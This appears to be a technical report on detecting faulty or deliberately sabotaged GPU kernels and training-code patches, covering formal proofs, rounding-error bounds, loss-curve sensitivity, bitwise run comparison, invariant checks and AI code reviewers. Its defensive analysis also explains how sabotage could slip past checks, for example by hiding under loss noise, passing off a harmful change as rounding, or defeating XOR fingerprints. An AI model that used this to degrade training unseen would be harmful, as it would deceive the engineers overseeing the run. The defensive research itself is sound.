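| TrainVerify | Distributed plan | The plan matches the undivided model | The kernels and communication work correctly |
| Mirage | Tensor programs | Two programs agree with high probability | The programs use only supported operations |
| ProofWright | CUDA | A kernel is safe, and in some cases matches PyTorch | The translation into the proof system is accurate |
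| Kuiper | CUDA-like code | A kernel computes a given formula without data races | The formula is the right one |

### When lower precision counts as equivalent

RACER, Volta, Dirigo and Kuiper all treat numbers as exact. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as leaving the value unchanged. Suppose one kernel adds an update u to a weight w in fp32, and another does so in bf16. Both have the formula w + u, so such a checker would report them as equivalent, even though the bf16 kernel can lose a small update entirely.

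Exact arithmetic also hides errors that don't involve a change of format. For example, the faster variance formula that became inaccurate on larger inputs is algebraically correct, so an equivalence checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept it. Tests with large, nearly equal inputs are a better way to catch this error.

A simple script would help detect changes of number format. PTX instructions specify the format they use, so the script could list the formats in the old and new kernels and report any new use of a less precise one. The reviewer would then know when to ask for measured errors.

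Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, avoid the problem by reasoning about fp32 arithmetic itself, including rounding. They had AI models write 30 small kernels and prove in Lean, a proof language, that each gave exactly the same results as a PyTorch description. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 18. The process rejected a softmax kernel that ignored NaN where PyTorch would have passed it on. A proof about real numbers would have missed this difference, because NaN isn't a real number.

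A kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order usually fails such a strict check, although most fast kernels do exactly that. Driscoll and colleagues chose exact arithmetic for Volta partly for this reason. The proofs by Browne and colleagues also cover only fp32 and a sequential version of each kernel. The method is most useful for patches that shouldn't change the results at all, such as refactors.

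### Bounding the rounding error

Another approach is to accept that rounding differs and prove a limit on the difference. FPTaylor, Daisy and Gappa do this for short formulas. They start from the rule that a computed result equals the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. For fp32, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and for bf16 it is about 0.0039.

Consider the sum x + y + z, where each number is between 0 and 1. The computer rounds after each of the two additions, so it gets

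((x + y)(1 + δ₁) + z)(1 + δ₂)

Subtracting the exact sum leaves the error:

(x + y)δ₁ + (x + y + z)δ₂ + (x + y)δ₁δ₂

Since x + y is at most 2 and x + y + z is at most 3, the error is at most

2u + 3u + 2u² ≈ 5u

The error bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ in fp32 and 0.02 in bf16. If a project allows an error of 10⁻⁶, the fp32 version meets the limit for every input in the range, but the bf16 version doesn't. The bound therefore reveals a loss of precision that can't appear in a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

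The tools differ in how they find the bound. Gappa works with ranges of possible values and can produce a proof for another program to check. FPTaylor keeps the δ's as symbols and searches for the largest total error. Daisy combines several such methods and can choose number formats that keep the error within a given limit.

For long sums, the bound can become too loose to be useful. If a kernel adds 4,096 fp32 numbers between 0 and 1 one after another, the same reasoning gives

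(2 + 3 + … + 4,096)u ≈ 0.5

With random inputs, the typical error would be only about 0.002, so a kernel could lose a lot of precision and still be within the bound. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 12 rounds and lowers the bound to about 0.003. Because the bound depends heavily on how the kernel arranges its additions, the tool has to follow that arrangement exactly.

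The number of operations is also a problem. In a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each output cell requires 4,096 products and 4,095 additions. If the kernel rounds after every one, FPTaylor's approach would need more than 8,000 δ's for a single cell. With negative numbers, the exact result may also be close to zero while the bound stays large. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds for reordered tensor calculations aren't informative, since the worst cases come from contrived inputs. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues leave error limits to future work.

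For now, error bounds are practical for short calculations, such as an activation function or one step of an optimizer. For matrix multiplication and other long sums, measuring the error against an fp64 reference is more informative, even though it covers only the tested inputs.

### What the proofs take for granted

A proof, like a differential test, doesn't show that a kernel is correct if the reference is wrong, so the patch's author shouldn't choose the reference. In Kuiper, a vague formula is also a risk, because a kernel can satisfy it without computing the right result. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore manually inspected the formula for each kernel they proved.

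Most of the kernel proofs also apply only to particular array sizes. Vu and Tan checked the rotary embedding for two words with four numbers each, which was enough to expose the bug. But the KernelBench kernel that skipped ReLU did so at only one input size, so a proof at another size wouldn't have revealed it. A project can record the sizes and launch settings from a real training run and use them for the proofs. If those sizes are too large, it can check smaller ones and sizes just above and below any limit in the code.

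RACER and Volta check PTX, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler that produced it from CUDA or Triton. But a different compiler version may produce different PTX, so the project should confirm that training uses the PTX it checked. Nvidia's software then translates PTX into machine code. The proofs don't cover that step, but differential tests do because they run the machine code.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also test machine code for races by delaying some of a kernel's memory operations and checking whether the output changes. This caught 92 of 143 synchronization errors that an AI agent had planted. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never affected the output and three were in code that never ran. The other 20 were between threads in the same group of 32, and the delays can't separate those threads. Volta can find races within such groups when it supports the kernel's instructions.

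Finally, a proof assumes that the GPU carries out its instructions correctly. A faulty chip can produce a wrong result from a correct kernel, but repeating the calculation on another GPU of the same model would usually reveal this. Hardware can also hide a mistake. Driscoll and colleagues found an AI-written kernel that read past the end of an array. On the three generations of Nvidia GPUs they tried, the extra reads returned zeros, so the kernel worked. Compute-sanitizer can miss such reads, but Volta reported the error. The fix was to check each position before reading it.

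## Would a training run's loss curve reveal a small deliberate degradation?

A small degradation probably wouldn't show in the loss curve, even though engineers watch large runs closely. Wasting 5% of a run's compute would raise the final loss by only about 0.003, and engineers seldom have a clean run for comparison. Comparing two runs bit for bit can expose far smaller errors, if one of them uses code the engineers trust.

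### What engineers record

Training software usually records the loss and the gradient norm at every step. Engineers also periodically test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on a set of questions to get evaluation scores. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) calls the signals in current use coarse and noisy, and argues that they give little help with many training errors.

Each point on a training loss curve is an average over every token in the batch. If an error raised the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.0001.

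The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. In a model with a billion weights and gradients of similar size, setting 1,000 of them to zero would lower the norm by about 0.00005%. The norm also doesn't measure direction. The gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a norm of 5, although they move the second weight in opposite directions.

Evaluation scores are even noisier. A model that answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which identical training runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

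Engineers can make all three signals more sensitive by splitting them up, for example recording the gradient norm of each layer and the loss on each kind of text. They should also use a separate program to calculate each checkpoint's loss on a fixed set of texts, because the loss in the training log comes from code that a patch might change. Keras once reported a wrong average even without any tampering.

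### What 5% of the compute is worth

The loss of a large model falls with the compute C spent on training, roughly according to

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants. If an error wastes a fraction δ of the compute, the run behaves as if it had only (1 − δ)C. For small δ, the loss then rises by about

α(L − E)δ

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.15 and the model's final loss is 0.4 above E. With δ = 5%, the loss rises by about 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.003. The table gives exact results for other values of δ, assuming a final loss of 2.

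| Compute wasted | Rise in loss | Rise as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0006 | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.044 | 2.2% |

Even an error that wasted half the compute would raise the loss by only about 2%. The rise is proportional to α, so with α = 0.05 it would be about a third as large.

Whether engineers could detect a 0.003 rise in loss depends on what they compare it with. Within a single run, the loss varies from step to step because each batch contains different text. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2 and a batch has 500,000 independent tokens, the batch's average loss varies by about 0.003. Averaging over 100 steps reduces this to about 0.0003, so batch noise isn't the main obstacle.

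With a clean copy of the run, the loss curves would be easy to compare. Wen and colleagues found that repeats of one model's training run differed in loss by at most 0.02%, which is 0.0004 for a loss of 2. A rise of 0.003 would be more than seven times as large. Runs with different seeds should differ more than these repeats did, because they start from different weights or read the data in a different order.

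If the seed changes the final loss by a standard deviation σ, and engineers want a difference d to stand out by three standard errors, they need about

18σ²/d²

clean runs and as many suspect ones. For d = 0.003, that is two of each if σ is 0.001, but 18 of each if σ is 0.003. Nobody repeats a very large run 18 times, so this kind of test is practical only on small models.

For the largest run, engineers can instead compare the loss with a forecast based on smaller runs. But if the faulty code wastes the same share of compute in the small runs, the forecast will include the damage. The formula becomes

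L = E + A(1 − δ)^(−α)·C^(−α)

which has the same shape as before, with A only 0.8% larger when δ is 5%. The large run would then match its forecast. To avoid this, a project can repeat some of the small runs with an older release or an independent framework.

The estimate assumes that the damage resembles wasted compute. A patch that harmed one rare skill could matter more yet raise the average loss even less. Only an evaluation of that skill would reveal it.

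### Faults under a normal-looking curve

Real faults confirm that a falling loss is weak evidence of correct training. Plumbline, a system used at Amazon, checks the training code for newly released models. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed convergence checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end.

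Some of these faults were large. In one, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a set of matrices transposed in all 32 of its "experts" (subnetworks). The matrices were square, so no check of their dimensions failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell, so the run passed. Recording each released model's expected loss on a fixed text, and stopping the run if the loss at the first step doesn't match, would catch this kind of error.

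Other faults barely affected the curve. In a run that kept its weights in bf16, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step didn't, because the updates were too small for the format. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model split among eight GPUs, one group of weights received eight times its correct gradient because the GPUs summed it twice.

Plumbline found 29 of the 32 silent problems first by comparing part of the training process with a trusted reference, and only one first through a whole run. For gradients, the reference is usually the model's own published code, running in fp32 on a CPU. The comparison fails if the error is more than four times the larger of two noise levels, one from repeating the run and one from using bf16. In the runs Wen and colleagues examined, errors reached 3.44 times the noise when there was no known defect, and failures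 with a known defect started at 4.35 times. A deliberate error could be much smaller than that. Repeating the comparison in fp32 would lower the noise and expose smaller errors, at least in code that doesn't depend on bf16.

### Faulty GPUs

More evidence comes from silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Like sabotage, this puts wrong numbers into a run that otherwise works, but nobody chooses where the errors occur.

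*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running a detector called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents led to visible training failures, such as a NaN loss. At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and engineers would usually not see it in their telemetry.

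*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that the loss often looks normal under hardware corruption, although such faults can also cause sharp spikes or make training diverge. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), models trained on faulty machines had a similar loss to correctly trained ones, but their weights drifted away from the correct weights. This drift doesn't prove damage, since changing a single bit of the initial weights can also lead to very different final weights, but it does mean that a matching loss doesn't show that two runs did the same computation.

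The size of a disturbance in the loss is also a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports the effects of injecting faults into different parts of a model. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", which attention uses to calculate how relevant words are to one another, caused the more persistent damage. Faults in several later calculations caused larger but shorter-lived changes in the loss. A loss curve that returns to normal after a brief spike therefore doesn't show that the model has recovered.

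*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that recomputing the last training step after a suspicious update effectively limited the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. This works for occasional hardware faults, but a faulty kernel could produce the same error again. If the first recomputation doesn't explain the suspicious update, the second should use a different kernel.

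Reruns can help distinguish a software error from a hardware fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs from the same checkpoint at ByteDance. At least six had loss spikes, but at different steps, which led engineers to suspect a defective GPU. A deterministic software error would recur at the same step if the data were the same. But errors from data races can vary from run to run, as hardware faults do, so engineers should also move the job to other machines. If the error still occurs there, the hardware is probably not the cause.

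### A small bias that did become visible

Some small errors grow until they are obvious. For more than two years, users reported that training GPT-2, a small language model, with FlashAttention in bf16 could fail suddenly after several thousand steps. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced one such failure to rounding errors that accumulated in one direction.

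Attention adds up lists of numbers, called values, giving more weight to the more relevant words. FlashAttention first gives the highest-scoring word, or every word tied for the highest score, a weight of exactly 1, then divides by the total of the weights at the end. In the failing run, some of the values were mostly negative. Adding two of these could produce a number with more digits than bf16 can hold, and rounding usually made the sum more negative. In one example, the exact sum was about −4.704, but bf16 stored −4.71875.

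The backward pass uses this output to compute the gradient, so the gradient was biased too. The resulting errors in the weights were similar across words and steps, so they added up instead of cancelling. The weights grew abnormally large, and eventually the loss exploded.

The failure came from a small part of the model. Using ordinary attention in only the second of the 12 layers prevented it, and so did computing the attention output in fp32 for only six of that layer's 12 attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel). Qiu and Yao also fixed the problem by changing the scaling so that tied words got weights below 1. This change doesn't affect the answer in exact arithmetic, so a proof that ignored rounding would have shown the stable and unstable versions to be equivalent. With the change, the small model trained for 600,000 steps without failing.

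This bias differs from a harmless-looking one because it feeds back on itself. A constant bias in a gradient usually moves a weight to a slightly wrong value, where it stays. Here the errors changed the weights in a way that allowed more damage. An error that starts at 10⁻⁵ and grows by 0.2% per step reaches 0.1 after about 4,600 steps, and for most of that time it would be too small to see in the loss.

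Qiu and Yao found the layer by tracking the spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix of weights can stretch its input. Engineers could record this norm for every layer and raise an alarm when one grows unlike the others. Their analysis covers one failure in GPT-2 models, so larger models may fail differently, and a saboteur couldn't easily predict which small errors would stay small.

### The race that took five days to find

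Noticing a problem in a training run is much easier than finding its cause. Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance run that trained a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, the gradient norm triggered an alert. Experts spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

The cause was a data race in PyTorch's backward kernel for the embedding table, which stores the numbers that represent each token. The race had been in the kernel for seven years, but it corrupted only a few rows of the gradient, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At step 3,080, this happened on one GPU. The optimizer then wrote the wrong values into the table, and the next forward pass spread their effect to other GPUs.

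At step 3,081, the loss differed from that of a correct run by about 0.00001 and the gradient norm by about 0.0000016. The loss was fluctuating by several tenths, so nobody could have noticed the difference without a matching clean run. The alert apparently came within a few hundred steps of the first error, but by then most GPUs held wrong numbers. In reruns, the symptoms appeared at other steps and in other layers, so the engineers looked in the wrong part of the program.

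When the race reappeared in a later run, engineers found it in about 15 minutes with OpGuard, the tool Zhou and colleagues built for such cases. A test that ran the embedding kernel many times on batches with different patterns of repeated tokens might have caught the race before training.

### Comparing runs bit for bit

OpGuard needs two runs that should perform the same calculation, so it fixes the seeds, data order, kernel choices and the order in which GPUs add up their results. It doesn't hide variation caused by thread timing, because a correct kernel should give the same result whatever the timing.

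The tool then runs a few steps to find operations that every correct version of the model must perform, such as an attention block. It adds a small kernel before and after each operation to compute a 32-bit fingerprint of its inputs and outputs. The fingerprint combines the numbers with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Changing any single bit changes the fingerprint, and only about one in four billion random errors would leave it unchanged.

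Finally, OpGuard lines up the two lists of fingerprints and reports the first operation whose results differ, so engineers know where to start looking.

Swapping two rows of a table leaves an XOR fingerprint unchanged, and two identical changes cancel each other out. Zhou and colleagues accept this because ordinary faults rarely behave that way, but a check against deliberate changes shouldn't assume the same. For important operations, engineers can compare the full arrays or use a cryptographic hash, which also depends on the order of the numbers.

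Engineers at ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 failures that simpler methods hadn't explained, and it helped diagnose all of them. For the 11 with reliable records, the original search had taken between four hours and 14 days. Engineers estimated 5 to 30 minutes for the same search with OpGuard. The bugs included race conditions, errors in recomputed results, an optimizer counter that was lost when a run resumed, and two cases of faulty hardware.

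For 14 of these 20 errors, the first mismatch came at step 1 or 2, and for 16 it came within 100 steps, so a short comparison before a long run could have caught most of them. Nine of the comparisons were between two runs of the same code, which exposes only errors that vary from run to run. The other errors needed a comparison with a different setting, a different framework or an earlier stable version, and a consistently wrong kernel would too.

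Zhou and colleagues also tried TTrace, which compares a distributed run with a trusted reference and allows for rounding. It detected 11 of the 20 bugs and, on average, narrowed the cause to about seven parts of the model and 46 kernels. It missed very small errors and intermittent races. The test wasn't entirely fair to TTrace, because only four of the cases could run on a single GPU as it normally requires, and the researchers had to supply another kind of reference for the rest. Even so, the result fits the general problem with tolerances. When the researchers removed OpGuard's controls on randomness and allowed differences of 10⁻³, it pinpointed only 7 of the 20 bugs.

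OpGuard also reports some harmless differences, such as unused memory with arbitrary contents. Engineers typically find 2 to 10 of these when they first use it on a new model, and add a rule to ignore each one. Reviewers should treat a new rule like a skipped test, because it could also hide a real error.

### Rules that a correct run should obey

Some checks don't need a second run. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrainCheck, which checks whether a new run obeys invariants, rules that hold throughout correct training. It learns these rules from working example programs, such as tutorials.

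BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. At one point, copies of weights that should have been identical on different GPUs drifted apart, which made the checkpoints invalid. The loss curve looked healthy, and engineers took ten days to notice the problem and another four to diagnose and fix it. Checking that the copies were equal after each update would have revealed the problem at the first step where they differed.

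TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries. This is much better than a loss curve could do, but the results concern accidental errors that break a recognisable rule. The example runs that TrainCheck learns its rules from can also contain the same error as the run being checked, so a project should use an older release for the examples and add rules by hand for the most important formulas.

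AEGIS uses algebraic rules to check results. For a matrix product AB, it adds up each row of the result and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, if the first row of A is (1, 2) and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of the product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If the GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the row would add up to 42 and fail the check. This takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

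A similar rule applies to part of attention's backward pass. Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, the gradients for the values must have the same total as the incoming gradients. The faulty softmax kernel, whose output rows added up to 384, would break this rule.

AEGIS is designed to find faulty chips, though at ByteDance it also caught one software error, in which a kernel wrote outside its array. After a suspicious sum, AEGIS repeats the calculation and reports a fault only if the results differ, so a consistently wrong kernel would pass. To use these rules against tampering, a project should repeat the calculation with an independent kernel and investigate any mismatch that persists. Someone other than the kernel's author should also write the code that computes the sums.

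### The cost of looking closer

| Check | Added training time | Errors it is best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | Almost none | Large errors, and small ones that grow |
| OpGuard, communication only | Up to 1% | Faulty machines |
| AEGIS | 0.86% | Faulty chips, and some software errors |
| SpareTrain | 3–14% | Faulty chips |
| OpGuard, selected operations | 25–44% | The first difference between two runs |
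| OpGuard, all operations | 78–94% | The same, with complete coverage |

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) performs every operation twice and reduces the overhead by using idle GPU time and work that training already repeats. This duplication protects well against random faults, but not against a tampered kernel.

The most thorough form of OpGuard nearly doubles training time, so it can't stay on for a whole run, but it doesn't need to. Running both the old and the new code for 100 steps in this mode takes about as much compute as 390 ordinary steps. That is 0.4% of a 100,000-step run, much less than the 5% loss of compute it would help avoid. Repeating the comparison from a few later checkpoints could also reveal errors that depend on unusual data or larger weights.

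Bitwise comparison requires deterministic training, but Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance found that determinism changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%. The slowdown may be larger in other projects, depending on which kernels they use.

### When the patch is supposed to change the numbers

Bitwise comparison works best for patches that shouldn't affect the results, such as code cleanup. It needs an earlier version that the engineers trust, and it can't verify a patch whose stated purpose is to change the numbers. A kernel that adds in a different order or uses fp16 instead of bf16 will fail the comparison at the first affected operation, whether or not the change is malicious.

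Several of OpGuard's own cases are ambiguous. In one, two versions of the AdamW optimizer combined their numbers differently, and their losses drifted apart. OpGuard could show where the difference began, but not which version was better. A saboteur could therefore describe a harmful change as an intended difference in precision.

Projects can limit this by requiring authors to split such patches in two. The first part reorganises the code but keeps the old arithmetic, and its results must match those of the previous release bit for bit. The second part changes only the arithmetic of the named operation. Reviewers can then compare the mean errors of the old and new versions on inputs from a real training run. If the new version has a larger bias, the author has to justify it before the long run starts, while the comparison still takes little compute.

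## Can AI reviewers find flaws that people miss?

Few projects have enough experts to examine every numerical patch closely, so some are giving part of the work to AI models. These models find bugs that people miss, including hundreds in the Linux kernel and 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. As of late 2026, the best models identify about three-quarters of real security flaws when given the patches that introduced them. The models do worse on logic errors, which numerical mistakes resemble, and their false alarms would far outnumber malicious patches.

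### Reading a diff

Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (March 2026) announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list. Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers had since fixed. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier.

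The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* documentation describes this as "in some sense" already above the human level. The test can't show that, because it includes only bugs that people missed, so human reviewers would score zero however good they were. A fair comparison would also include bugs that people caught. The documentation puts the false alarm rate at 20% or less, based on limited manual checks.

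*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had left a vulnerability in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model received the diff, its description and the rest of the code, and got credit only for explaining the actual cause of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models, graded the answers.

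*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured false alarms by including repaired versions of flawed patches. Its reviewer, PRGuard, first proposes a specific flaw and then looks for evidence of it in the surrounding code.

| Test | Model | Flaws identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushchin, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% of 1,000 | No figure |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 54 of 63 (86%) | 5 of 50 harmless patches (10%) |
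| | DeepSeek v4-pro | 52 of 63 (83%) | 4 of 50 harmless patches (8%) |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 78.1% of 265 | Not measured |
| | GPT-6 sol | 76.2% of 265 | Not measured |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% of 265 | Not measured |
| | MiniMax M3 | 32.5% of 265 | Not measured |

PRGuard's high scores come partly from easy cases. In 37 of the 63 flawed patches, the diff itself removed a protection, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both identified all 37. Of the other 26, GPT-5.5 identified 17 and DeepSeek identified 15.

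A company's own bugs may be harder for AI reviewers to find. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested agents on confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb. In the November 2026 results, GPT-5.5 found 57% of 40 flaws when it read the pull request that introduced each one (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at searching the whole codebase, finding 69% of 49 flaws.

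All these tests concern security flaws or Linux kernel bugs, not gradients or rounding. The closest category is probably logic errors, where the code is valid but does the wrong thing. The eight models in the October test identified 51.5% of these on average, compared with 73.1% of memory errors. Most of the flaws were accidental, and errors that someone hides on purpose may be harder to find. The nearest evidence for numerical code is from *KernelBench-Verified*, where four of the six kernels that both AI reviewers flagged were wrong.

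In 68% of misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave a different cause. For example, one nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program later freed. Four models instead flagged a failure to free the memory.

A wrong diagnosis can leave the real flaw in place even if the reviewer blocks the patch. Chen and colleagues found that CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 flawed patches but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence was outside the files the patch touched. For numerical code, a project can ask the AI reviewer for an input on which the patch gives a wrong result, then run the old and new code on it. If the results differ as predicted, the maintainer has a concrete discrepancy to investigate.

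### One malicious patch in 10,000

Suppose one patch in 10,000 is malicious, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of malicious patches and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million patches, 100 are malicious, and the reviewer flags 80 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless patches. The share of alarms that are real is

80 / (80 + 19,998) ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 250. A maintainer who treated every alarm as an accusation would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

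A 2% false alarm rate would mean about 60 false alarms for the 2,995 commits in PyTorch 2.14, which could still be a manageable workload. The bigger problem is that maintainers would see a real alarm only about once in four releases, and by then they might be dismissing alarms without reading them.

The measured false-alarm rates are higher than 2%. At DeepSeek's 8% in PRGuard, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The rate would be higher still if every comment counted as an alarm. Yang and colleagues also gave the models repaired versions of the 265 changes, and 60% to 97% of the resulting reviews, depending on the model, still reported at least one problem. Some of these problems may have been real, since the researchers had confirmed only that the original flaw was gone.

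Adding a security tool to a model can help it catch more flaws, but it may also write more comments. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points, but also raised its average number of comments per patch from 2.5 to 8.4.

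Linux developers disagree about whether Sashiko's comments are worth reading. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory for memory-management patches, cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes replies that this counts whole reviews, so the share of individual comments that are right is lower. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer complains of "useless noise", while another trusts Sashiko significantly more than human reviewers.

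An alarm that the calculation counts as false can still point to an honest bug, so it is worth reading. But to search for sabotage, a project needs a higher share of real alarms. It could limit the search to patches that touch arithmetic. If these were a tenth of all patches and included all the malicious ones, about 4% of alarms would be real. It could also require a second check, such as a test that fails. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, combining it with the narrower search would raise the share to about 62%. However, only 64% of malicious patches would be flagged by both checks, so a project should still run its ordinary tests on every patch.

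### Turning old bugs into new tests

A failing test gives a maintainer better evidence than a comment does, and AI models can write tests in large numbers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, built TransFuzz, which uses old bug reports to look for similar bugs elsewhere. (Fuzzing means running many generated programs to find faults.) The method has four steps:

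1. A model reads an old report and its fix, and notes which function failed, under what conditions, and how to recognise the wrong result.
2. The tool looks for functions that do similar things.
3. A model writes a test for each of these functions, including a rule for deciding whether the result is wrong.
4. If the test fails, another model reads a log of the run and judges whether the failure is a real bug.

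TransFuzz drew on 7,466 past PyTorch issues and generated 35,909 test programs for a total of $89. It found 31 previously unknown silent bugs, according to results published in April 2026. Of these, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30. TransFuzz used o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which date from 2024 and 2025, so current models could probably do better.

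Of the 31 bugs TransFuzz found, only one was a wrong gradient and four were wrong outputs. Most of the others were misleading messages or functions that didn't behave as expected. TransFuzz is therefore good evidence that AI-written tests find long-lived bugs, but weak evidence that they find arithmetic errors. AlignGuard's altered tests, which found 23 errors in PyTorch's compiler, are more relevant to arithmetic errors.

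The detection rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many silent bugs PyTorch contains. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the final filtering step on a small set of known cases. GPT-4.1 mini kept 90% of the real bugs, and 66% of the cases it kept were real. In the full search, the false-positive rate was 28.6%.

Some false alarms came from applying a rule to the wrong function. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so a test can reasonably require a × b = b × a. A model applied this rule to a function that calculates remainders, where order matters: 5 divided by 3 leaves 2, but 3 divided by 5 leaves 3. The test therefore failed on correct code, a mistake that the filter caught.

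In a harder case, the compiled and ordinary versions of an attention function gave different gradients. PyTorch's developers first marked the difference as high priority but, after several rounds of discussion, decided it was acceptable rounding error. Someone defending a deliberate error could also blame rounding, so developers should ask for measurements of the error before accepting that explanation.

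TransFuzz tested released versions of PyTorch. A project can apply such tests to a patch by running them on the code before and after the change. If a test fails only after the change, the patch probably caused the failure. If it fails both times, the cause is an older bug or a bad test. The choice of inputs still matters. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (June 2026) reports that a comparison with boundary sizes and suitable tolerances caught every faulty kernel in a set covering 24 operations and passed every correct one.

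### References and proofs written by AI

AI can also write the reference implementation that a kernel is compared against, as it did for some of the kernels Vu and Tan checked. An AI-written reference may contain the same mistake as the kernel, so a person should check the reference against the formula, or against an established PyTorch operation on small inputs.

A proof checker can reduce the need to trust the AI. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), experts first define what each GPU instruction and PyTorch operation does. AI agents then write a proof that a new kernel matches its PyTorch version, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects the proof. An agent's mistake leaves the kernel unproved but doesn't lead Lean to approve a wrong one.

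In the November 2026 results, GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 simple kernels correct, and Opus 5.5 proved all five more complex ones correct. LARK also rejected every kernel that the researchers had altered to compute something else. Of ten kernels from widely used software for running language models, it proved nine correct and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

LARK's advantage is clearest for errors that depend on timing. One example is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that lacks a single instruction to make threads wait for one another. The kernel can pass every test if the threads happen to run in the right order, but the attempted proof fails and shows where two threads use the same memory.

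A kernel can be correct even if the proof fails, as may be the case for the two simple kernels that GLM 5.3 couldn't prove. Maintainers can treat failed proofs like RACER's "unknown" results and examine those kernels by other means. LARK uses exact arithmetic and doesn't detect writes outside the kernel's arrays, so projects still need to measure rounding errors and run memory checks.

### Shared blind spots

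All eight models tested by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. If the models had made independent mistakes, the chance that all eight missed a given flaw would be the product of their individual miss rates, or about 0.02%, and the expected number of such flaws would be about 0.05. The overlap might reflect similar training data, but Yang and colleagues point out that some flaws may have been very hard, or the grading too strict.

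Shared blind spots matter more when AI also writes the code. If a model gets a formula wrong when writing a kernel, a similar model may miss the error in review. The October test doesn't measure this, because it compared reviewers with one another and not with whoever wrote the code. A sensible precaution is to use a reviewing model from a different developer, and to have either a person derive the formula or a proof checker confirm it.

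The amount of code to review is also growing quickly. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. Not all of these commits came from AI, but *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets*, an article from the Linux news site LWN, describes a large influx of AI-assisted patches to the Linux kernel, mostly from developers the community didn't know.

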